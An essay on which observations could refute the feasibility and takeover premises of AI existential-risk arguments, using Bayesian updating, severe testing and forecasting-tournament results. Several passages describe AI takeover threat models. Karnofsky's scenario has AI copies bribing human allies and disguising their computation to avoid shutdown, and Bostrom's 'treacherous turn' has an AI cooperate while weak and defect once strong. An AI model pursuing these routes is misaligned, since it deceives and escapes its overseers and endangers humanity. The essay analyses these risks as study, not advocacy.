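# Observations that could refute the feasibility and takeover premises of AI risk arguments

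## What do the feasibility and takeover premises claim?

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Many of their arguments rest on two premises about ability. The feasibility premise is that people can build AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive work. The takeover premise is that such AI, if it tried, could overpower humanity despite resistance. Both premises concern machines that did not exist when their best-known defenders wrote, so it is fair to ask what could count as evidence against them before such machines are built. That depends on the wording, because each premise has stronger and weaker versions, and an observation can refute one version without refuting another.

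The reasoning goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Bostrom made this the centre of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected only a short step from human-level machines to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive domain. Carlsmith (2021) treated the subject more cautiously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The bleakest treatment is *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), a popular book by two leaders of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

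### Where the premises sit in the argument

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can build AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive work (feasibility).
2. Someone will build it and put it to use.
3. Such AI would have goals that give it reason to take power from humans (goals).
4. Such AI, if it tried, could overpower humanity despite resistance (takeover).
5. Therefore AI will take power from humanity, and this will be an existential catastrophe.

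The third step is about what the AI would want, and its defenders argue for it on separate grounds. John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) sets out Bostrom's version of the argument in numbered form. One thesis, about power, is that the first superintelligence could obtain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Two more are about goals. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that AIs with very different final goals would still tend to pursue the same means, such as resources. An argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, has a separate box for feasibility, the claim that superintelligence within this century is "a serious possibility".

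Two reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares each doubt one premise without disputing the other. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, and likens human plans for containing one to a cookie raid by five-year-olds, but doubts that anyone will manage to build one. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, does not contest feasibility but doubts the takeover premise, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power.

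The difference between "can" and "will" also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on work that could lead to superintelligence. If governments imposed one and it held, the "will" claim would be false, but nobody would have learned anything about the "can" claim.

Carlsmith divides the argument more finely and gives each step a probability, conditional on the steps before it.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
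|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Versions that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
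| Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the rows gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the numbers unstable, and in May 2022 raised the total to more than 10% without revising the individual steps in print. Feasibility is the first row, and takeover is roughly the fifth. Using the original figures, certainty about feasibility would raise the total only to about 8%, while strong evidence against it would push the total towards zero. Changing the fifth row could raise the total further, to nearly 13% if it were set at 100%, while setting it at 4% would lower the total to about half of one percent. These calculations simplify by holding the other rows fixed. Carlsmith notes that a strategically sophisticated AI is less likely to bid for power if it expects to fail, so evidence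 about whether AI could win is also evidence about whether it would try.

The fifth row also differs from the takeover premise because by that point AI has already sought power and done great damage, and the 40% reflects how well people respond as much as how strong the AI is. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly treats capability, power-seeking and disempowerment as separate claims.

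### How strong is the feasibility premise?

In its weakest form, the feasibility premise is that no natural law prevents a machine from thinking far better than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this, and Carlsmith supplies numbers. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip runs at roughly two billion cycles a second. These figures are good evidence that the brain's constraints are specific to brains, but they show much less about how to turn faster switching into better thinking. Refuting this version of the premise would require finding a limit on cognition that applies to every possible machine, and the shortcomings of a particular AI system could not establish such a limit.

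A stronger version is that people can build such AI in practice, at a cost somebody will pay. Whether this is true depends partly on how capable the AI must be. Bostrom's superintelligence has to excel in virtually all domains, while Carlsmith requires only that AI outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. Lasting weakness in a few areas of thought would therefore count against superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but AI might still meet Carlsmith's threshold.

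Adding a date makes the claim easier to refute. Carlsmith's date is 2070. Bostrom reported surveys of experts on human-level machine intelligence, defined as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom thought these answers left too little probability for later dates. If no such machine existed by the end of 2075, that would be strong evidence against the experts' forecasts but little evidence against the claim that people can build one eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares make this more open-ended kind of claim. Kraus quotes them as saying that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", and the publisher's description of their book narrows this only to "years or decades".

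The most demanding version is that the techniques now in use, chiefly training neural networks with more data and computing power, will be enough. This version implies the undated ones, but not the reverse. Ten years of heavy spending on these techniques with no improvement would be strong evidence against the claim about method and some evidence against any early date, but almost no evidence about what physics allows. Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster if superintelligence is built with "anything remotely like current techniques", which does not commit them to the view that current techniques will be enough to build it.

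The history of the field illustrates this distinction. Early programs often searched through every possible combination of steps, which works for short problems but fails abruptly for longer ones. Bostrom gives the example of a logical system with five axioms, where finding a five-line proof means checking 3,125 sequences and finding a 50-line proof means checking about 10<sup>35</sup>. Funding and confidence collapsed in the 1970s, and again in the late 1980s after expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, proved costly and brittle. Each collapse discredited a method and the forecasts based on it. Neural networks later did much that the older methods could not. Bostrom rightly concludes that past overprediction does not show AI to be impossible, although a long run of missed dates is a good reason to distrust the next forecast.

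### What would count as a takeover?

Arguments for the takeover premise usually rely on comparisons. Bostrom observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war with superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. In an online supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they add the example of Stockfish, a chess program. A human opponent can't foresee its moves but can still be confident that it will win. They use this example to explain why they predict humanity's defeat without knowing how it would happen.

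Carlsmith finds the comparison with other species suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI they build. Chess is also unusual in that everything relevant is on the board. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that in some domains, including the prediction of human brains, even unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited success. Such a ceiling would weaken the takeover premise but not the feasibility premise, since a machine could reach the ceiling and still think far better than any person.

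Proponents also disagree about who would take over and how fast. In Bostrom's main scenario, a single system pulls far ahead. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, says that once an AI holds a decisive strategic advantage, "any attempt to stop it will fail". This is nearly true by definition, so the open question is whether any AI could get such a lead, which depends heavily on speed. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of the book hosted by Katja Grace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small project whose productivity rose a thousandfold would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a decisive lead was plausible if capabilities jumped quickly and took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

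Other versions of the takeover premise require neither a single leading group nor a sudden jump in capability. Carlsmith distinguishes four things that people conflate as "take-off", namely fast progress, progress that breaks with past trends, progress that leaves one group far ahead, and progress driven by AI improving AI. The report assumes none of them. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* likewise allows for AI that gains control gradually by accumulating wealth and resources, and one of the four routes in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) is a slow handover in which economic incentives lead people to give AI more and more control. If several companies stayed level with one another for years, that would be good evidence against Bostrom's scenario but hardly any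 against the gradual ones. Evidence against those would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from societies that noticed AI systems gaining improper influence and reliably took it back. Carlsmith thinks this could happen, citing the limits that countries have placed on nuclear power and human cloning, but gives the slow response to climate change as a counterexample.

The arguments also differ in the outcome they predict. For Carlsmith, a takeover is complete when nearly all humans have permanently lost power, whether or not they survive. Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it overwhelmingly more likely than survival, but deny that their book's title expresses complete certainty. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) sets a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough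 power to threaten catastrophic harm to society but not necessarily to dominate the world. These outcomes require different abilities. An AI that still depended on people to run power stations and chip factories might be able to govern them, but it would destroy itself if it killed them all. An AI that could release a lethal pathogen might be unable to run a world afterwards.

The claim that AI would succeed if it tried to take power is separate from the claim that it would try. Good behaviour by AI systems is evidence only about their goals, and it may be poor evidence even of those. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough to win. Danaher worried that, on this view, no amount of testing could reassure anyone. An attempt to take power that people detect and defeat is more informative. It supports the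 claim that AI would try and, at that system's level of ability, counts against the claim that it would succeed.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

This leaves open how capable the AI would have to be. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he sets aside whether AI would attack humanity and considers only what would happen if it did. He imagines an AI that can do everything a person working remotely at a computer can do, but no more.

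The argument turns on the difference between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. Karnofsky takes figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and assumes that such a system arrives around 2036. Training takes 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations. Running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run the system for

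10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds,

or about 300 million years, which is the same as some 300 million copies working for one year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and do research on running more cheaply, and so might come to number in the billions.

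Karnofsky argues that AIs could avoid having their servers switched off by recruiting or bribing human allies to rent property for them, or by making a company's computers appear to be doing ordinary work, until they had a base that was safe from shutdown. He answers the objection that rival companies and governments would have their own AI by arguing that, if the AIs act together, what matters is their total strength compared with that of humans.

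The number of copies depends heavily on its inputs. If each copy needed a hundred times more computing power to run, the initial population would be about three million, closer in size to one large army than to a rival civilisation. Karnofsky's conclusion depends even more on the proviso that the AIs act together. Carlsmith warns that AIs able to outperform the best individual workers might not outperform the best human organisations, which would have advanced technology and perhaps trustworthy AI of their own. Kraus expects that billions of capable AI agents could exist by then and that some might side with people. The question about goals is therefore still partly relevant to Karnofsky's calculation, because what matters is how many AIs would be willing to join in.

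Even so, the argument changes which limits on skill would count as evidence against a takeover. If AI never became better than the best humans at persuading people or forecasting events, a single brilliant system would be much less likely to manipulate its way to power. That limit would not refute Karnofsky's scenario, since he never assumed more than human skill. It would count against his scenario to find that AI cannot carry out long projects without human help, that copies are too expensive to run in large numbers, that they fail to coordinate, or that people can reliably find and shut down the machines they run on.

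## What could count as evidence against the premises?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Claims that something exists do not meet this condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns. Failing to find one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere, so no finite search could prove the claim false, though a single unicorn would prove it true. The reverse holds for "All swans are white", which one black swan would refute but no number of white swans could prove.

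Without a date, the feasibility premise is only that at least one design for an AI far more capable than people would work and is within human reach. Each failed system rules out one design, or perhaps a family of designs, and leaves countless others. Adding a date makes the premise easier to refute, since "Someone will have built a superintelligence by the end of 2100" is false if 2101 begins without one.

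Popper thought that untestable claims could still be true or useful. The idea that the Earth goes round the Sun yielded no testable predictions at first, but astronomers later found ways to test it. Existence claims can also become testable when someone joins them to a theory. Chemists looked in vain for element 72 until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict its properties. The feasibility premise becomes testable in the same way when its defenders explain how the machine would come about, for instance by claiming that AI's abilities will keep rising with the computing power developers use. If abilities stopped rising while computing power kept growing, that explanation would be wrong, but the premise itself could still be true.

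Even a claim with a deadline isn't settled until the deadline passes, and a government deciding now how to regulate AI can't wait until 2101. Until then, evidence against either premise can only make it less likely.

### How far a plateau should lower confidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it is

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio below 1 lowers confidence in the claim, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

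Suppose someone is 90% confident that superintelligence will exist by 2100, which is odds of 9 to 1. AI then goes through a ten-year capability plateau, a stretch in which the best systems stop improving although effort and resources keep growing. This person thinks such a plateau had a 20% chance of happening if superintelligence is coming by 2100, and an 80% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter, so the new odds are

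9 × ¼ = 2.25 to 1,

which is a probability of about 0.69. These numbers are invented, but they show that a decade of stagnation could triple someone's doubts and still leave them thinking that superintelligence was more likely than not.

The answer depends heavily on the 20% and the 80%, which nobody has measured. Someone impressed by AI's recovery from earlier slumps might think a ten-year plateau could easily precede success by 2100, and raise the 20% to 50%. Their confidence would then fall only to about 0.85. So two people could start from the same figure, see the same plateau and reasonably disagree about what it meant. A second plateau might also count for less than the first. If the same chip shortage caused both, anyone who knew about the shortage would already have had some reason to expect the second.

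Some observations are much weaker evidence. One is that superintelligence does not arrive in the next few years. The same person might give this a 95% chance if superintelligence is coming by 2100, and it is certain if superintelligence is not coming by then. The ratio is 0.95, which lowers their confidence from 0.90 to about 0.895. Small reductions like this add up slowly. If the person spread the chance of arrival evenly over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, they would still be about 82% confident if superintelligence had not arrived by the end of 2063, and 55% confident if it had not arrived by the end of 2090. Almost all of the fall would come in the last few decades, and much of it in the last ten years.

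Someone who expected superintelligence soon would lose confidence sooner. If they thought it had an 80% chance of arriving in the first ten years, given that it arrives by 2100, a decade without it would lower their confidence in the 2100 premise from 0.90 to about 0.64. For someone who holds only the undated premise that people can eventually build superintelligence, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1, because building it might take any length of time.

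### Why evidence has to be able to go either way

If a plateau would lower confidence, a decade without one has to raise it. In the example, the overall chance of a plateau is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%. If it does not happen, the odds go up fourfold to 36 to 1, and confidence rises to about 0.97. Weighting the two results by their chances gives 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.97, which is 0.90 again. Yudkowsky named this balance in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), and wrote it as

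P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E),

where H is the claim, E is the observation, and P(H|E) is the probability of the claim once the observation has been made. The two changes need not be the same size. Here a plateau is the less expected result, so it would move confidence by 21 percentage points, against only 7 for its absence.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because they believed witches pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too, but if calm makes guilt more likely, fear must make it less likely.

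The rule applies to both sides of the argument about AI. A proponent who becomes more confident in the takeover premise when an AI breaks out of a secure test environment should become less confident, if only slightly, when a similar environment contains an AI. A sceptic who treats every AI blunder as evidence against feasibility must count it as evidence for feasibility when a system does something the sceptic thought it could not do.

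Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He began by correcting a common mistake, explaining that people can often predict which way new evidence will move them. In the plateau example, the person has a 74% chance of becoming more confident, but can't expect to be more confident on average, because the smaller chance of a large fall cancels out the larger chance of a small rise.

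In Carlsmith's main example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be frighteningly capable. They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so today they should put it at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Carlsmith suspects that many people in this position would say something like 10%, because a distant machine doesn't feel real, and would then jump to 50% when they saw it, even though nothing surprising had happened to justify the jump.

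Carlsmith made a mistake of this kind. The figures in the 2021 report implied a risk of only about 8% once the relevant AI existed. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when faced with such AI, and raised the estimate partly for this reason.

The rule also limits how far people can expect to change their minds. Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their confidence in something will later be *x* times as high. If someone at 10% thought they had a 60% chance of later reaching 20%, those cases alone would contribute 12 percentage points to their average future confidence, so they should already be at 12% or more. The same limit applies to doubt. A person who is 90% sure of a premise can expect at most a one in five chance of ever falling to 50%, and for a person who is 99% sure the limit is one in fifty. Very confident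 proponents must therefore think it very unlikely that they will ever meet strong evidence against their view, but they can still say what it would be.

The same limit applies to sceptics. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Anyone who holds that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will ever see evidence that raises it above 0.2%. Carlsmith also warns against taking this arithmetic too seriously, because sometimes an earlier estimate was wrong, and it is better to admit that and correct it than to stay consistent.

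Evidence about the two premises may also arrive at different times. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace in which someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall there would be big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is therefore 8%. If the river is safe, they expect to pass a sign after one mile. If they see no sign, the risk rises to 10%, and they could have predicted that this would probably happen even though they expect to survive. Similarly, someone who accepts feasibility but doubts the takeover premise should expect to become somewhat more worried as AI improves, because evidence that powerful AI is coming will reach them before evidence about whether people could withstand it. But the missing sign raises the boat passenger's risk by only two percentage points, so they would need some further reason to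 raise their estimate to 50%.

### Weak tests and severe ones

Evidence counts for little when the test was almost certain to come out as it did. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have been very likely to do worse in the test if it were false. A claim that meets both conditions has passed a severe test. For example, catching no small fish with a wide-meshed net does not severely test the claim that a lake contains none, because small fish would slip through the net anyway.

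Suppose a sceptic claims that AI cannot complete a month-long engineering project without help, and a small chatbot fails at one. The failure fits the claim, but the chatbot would have failed even if the best system could do the work easily. The test is more severe if the testers use the strongest system they can get, give it the tools and time it would have in practice, and try hard to make it succeed. Successes need the same scrutiny, because passing an exam after training on the answers doesn't show that a system understands the subject.

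If the best available AI system fails a severe test, that is good evidence about what AI can do this year but weak evidence about what a much more capable successor could do. A pattern of failures could be stronger evidence. If systems improved greatly at most kinds of work for ten years but made no progress at one, that would suggest an obstacle that greater general ability does not remove.

Mayo also criticises how some statisticians use likelihood ratios. A ratio compares only two hypotheses, so it can strongly favour one that nobody has tested well. Mayo takes an example from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend such ratios. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", and so favours "90% of swans are white" over it by an infinite margin. But it does almost nothing to show that the figure is 90% rather than, say, 30%. Similarly, a long plateau might strongly favour "AI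 levels off near human ability" over "superintelligence arrives by 2035" without testing the possibility that a new method succeeds in 2070.

The plateau calculation partly avoids this problem, since superintelligence either exists by 2100 or does not. But if it does not, it might be impossible, it might arrive in 2150, or governments might have prevented anyone from building it. The 80% in the example is an average over these very different futures, so the calculation does not show which to expect.

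### Why nobody can safely test the takeover premise

A severe test of the takeover premise would require an AI far more capable than people to try to take power while people did their best to stop it. If the premise is true, humanity would lose. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, everyone would die, so nobody could report the result.

Humanity's survival so far is not evidence against the premise that a superintelligence could overpower us. No superintelligence has existed yet, so our survival is equally likely whether the premise is true or false, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. Survival does show that existing systems either have not tried to take power or have not been able to. This counts against any prediction that systems of this strength would already have taken over, but it is weak evidence about stronger ones.

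The prediction of extinction is also hard to test because people can only ever observe that they have survived. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give an observation when nobody could have observed the alternative. This is less of a problem for takeover as Carlsmith defines it, since people could lose all their power and still be alive to notice.

Researchers can still test parts of the premise by measuring whether AI is better than people at persuasion or hacking, and whether defenders with good tools can stop it.

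Proponents sometimes reply that everything might look fine until shortly before disaster. Carlsmith accepts that some dangers are like this, such as a car crash, which a driver usually has no reason to expect until a second or so before it happens. But he objects to applying the point in only one direction, and recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say in 2018 that they would "accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". If warning signs are more likely when the premise is true, then years without them should count at least slightly against it. A proponent can dismiss those years as evidence only if warning signs are equally likely either way, and in that case seeing warning signs wouldn't support the premise either.

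### Having no evidence and having evidence against

A critic might show that a popular argument for the takeover premise is bad. This weakens the case for the premise, but it is not evidence that people would win.

A single probability does not show this difference. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, suggests two further measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. In the paper's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap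 between Belief and Plausibility comes from not knowing what is on the other three sides.

Lohn proposes that experts assessing AI divide their judgement into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). The probability of catastrophe is then C ÷ (C + N). An expert who assigns 0.25 to C, 0.75 to N and 0 to I gives a probability of 25%, and so does an expert who assigns 0.001 to C, 0.003 to N and 0.996 to I. The first expert thinks there is a strong case against catastrophe, while the second thinks very little is known either way.

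The same method can separate two ways of losing confidence in the takeover premise. The figures below are invented.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| An argument for the premise fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| New evidence shows that defence works | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

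The probability falls to 50% in both cases, but Plausibility falls only when there is new evidence that defence works. A government might reasonably fund more research if the argument has failed, and buy more of the defences that worked if there is new evidence for them.

Lohn also shows that two groups could disagree greatly about the risk while seeing equally strong evidence for it. In one study, a sceptical group put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could hold the same Belief of 0.0005 if the sceptics see strong evidence against extinction and the concerned group sees almost none. Nobody asked the groups to put numbers on the evidence for and against, so this is only a possibility. Given the reasons the groups offered, Lohn thinks it more likely that the concerned group would have reported more evidence for catastrophe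 and the sceptics more evidence against it.

The method has serious weaknesses. For the expert with 0.996 ignorance, the whole probability depends on a few thousandths of evidence, so the three separate numbers are more informative than the one calculated from them. Combining several experts' judgements is even harder. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each judgement is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32, higher than either expert's. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 0.042 under one standard rule and 0.03 under another. These rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful when most of them have read the same books. For those cases Lohn recommends a different method that works more like an average.

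### What makes a good refuting condition

A refuting condition is an observation, named before the outcome is known, that would substantially lower confidence in a premise. The timing matters because people who already know what happened can nearly always find an explanation that fits. Mayo quotes the statistician Barnard's remark that every hypothesis has a rival, which is that things had to turn out the way they did. Many Bayesians reply that the strength of evidence does not depend on when someone thought of a hypothesis. But arguments about AI use words like "plateau" and "superhuman" that are easy to reinterpret later, which is a practical reason to define them early.

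Writing down what would refute a premise is not enough if the proponent can change it later. Rubin (2025) argues that preregistering a scientific test does not make its severity easier to judge when researchers may depart from the plan. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted some changes made after a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unknown planet. They calculated where it should be and found Neptune in 1846. Popper contrasted this with Marxists who, after capitalism had failed to collapse, blamed counter-revolutionaries without predicting anything new. A proponent whose date for superintelligence passes might say that progress needs a new method. This is a legitimate revision if they can name the method and say what it should achieve by when, and an excuse if they cannot.

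Both sides must also be able to observe the condition and agree that it has happened. "AI lacks real understanding" does not meet this requirement unless someone specifies a task that a system without understanding could not do. For the takeover premise, the observation must come while people can still act on it, which rules out waiting to see whether a takeover succeeds.

A condition for giving up a premise needs a date, for much the same reason that the feasibility premise does. If a proponent promises to reconsider "if progress stops", a sceptic can point to any slow year as evidence that it has, and the proponent can always ask for another year.

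Lastly, the observation should be unlikely if the premise is true and considerably more likely if it is false. The prediction "AI systems will still make silly mistakes in 2030" has a date and is easy to check, but both sides expect it to come true. The discovery of a physical law that prevents any machine from thinking better than a person would refute the feasibility premise, but almost nobody expects it, so a proponent risks little by naming it. Forecasters use a measure called value of information, which accounts for both how likely an observation is and how much it would change someone's mind.

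Some proponents say that endpoints are easier to predict than paths, so they name few observations that would count against the premises. This can be reasonable, but if a theory makes no predictions about the path, events along the path can't support it either.

Usable evidence against the feasibility premise might be that the best AI system at the end of 2036 scores no higher than the best system of 2026 on an agreed set of difficult tests, even though spending on research and computing power has risen every year. The tests would need to leave plenty of room for improvement, since a system that already scores 99% can hardly do better. Each side would also have to state before 2036 how likely it thought this result was, because nobody could work out how far the result should change anyone's mind without those two estimates.

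## Which events did forecasters say in advance would change their minds?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people which events would change their minds about AI risk. The participants said how likely each event was and what they would believe if it happened. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024 and published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

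The project grew out of a larger contest, described in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Over four months in 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Eighty were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, and 89 were experts. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and neither group had persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more time.

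### The 2023 experiment

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Most came through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

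The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year. An AI that took all power from humans but kept billions of them alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55%, partly because they had come to think takeover without extinction was more likely. So a lower forecast in this study does not always mean less confidence in the takeover premise.

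| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Part of the small movement came from outside the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited governments and the public beginning to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap very well, because in a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them.

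Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour.

### Measuring how much an answer would matter

To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used value of information, which combines how likely an event is with how far it would move someone. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and says she would then put catastrophe at 28%. Her two possible future estimates have to average out at her present one, so if the event does not happen she must be at

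(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65 = 0.157, or 15.7%.

The organisers asked each participant only what they would believe if an event happened, and calculated what that participant would believe if it did not.

Writing U for the catastrophe and C for the event, the formula is

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U)).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

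KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

KL comes from scoring forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If *p* is the right probability, KL is how much a forecaster should expect their score to improve by switching from *q* to *p*. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because many participants were moving between very low probabilities, and they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The formula still scores the second change higher, at about 0.0015 compared with 0.00017 for the first.

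For Alice, with logarithms to base 10, the sum is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045. The maximum is 0.217, which she would get from an oracle that told her for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The question therefore gives her about 2% of the maximum.

This was typical of the better questions. Among those due to be settled by 2030, the best question for the concerned group was 2.4% as valuable as an oracle to its median member, and the best for the sceptics was 1.15% as valuable to theirs. When each person's own most valuable question was used instead, the medians were 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

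### What would reassure the concerned group

Value of information favours events that have a fair chance of happening. A refuting condition can be worth stating even if it is unlikely, so the table shows how far each event would change people's forecasts if it happened. It lists the events that would most lower the concerned group's median, and two weaker ones about what AI can do. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that each figure implies for someone who starts at 25%. "Alignment" is the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

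| Result by 2030 | Chance the group gave it | Estimate of catastrophe afterwards | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts picked by the concerned group agree that someone has found a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 0.06 |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their own estimate of catastrophe has halved | 20% | 6% | 0.19 |
| Someone builds a capable language model that never describes violence, whatever the input, and can explain why it never will | 10% | 8% | 0.26 |
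| Enforced international agreements halt work on AI capabilities for six months or more | 5% | 9% | 0.30 |
| Yearly corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 10% | 0.33 |
| No AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 35% | 16% | 0.57 |
| No evaluator finds that leading AI can replicate on its own, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 75% | 23% | 0.89 |

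Most of the large reductions have little to do with whether powerful AI is possible or could win a conflict. The first two rows are about whether people can control AI's goals. The model that never describes violence appealed to several participants for a similar reason, because building one would require a much better understanding of how language models work internally. A six-month halt would show that governments can act together, but it would not show what AI could do if they didn't.

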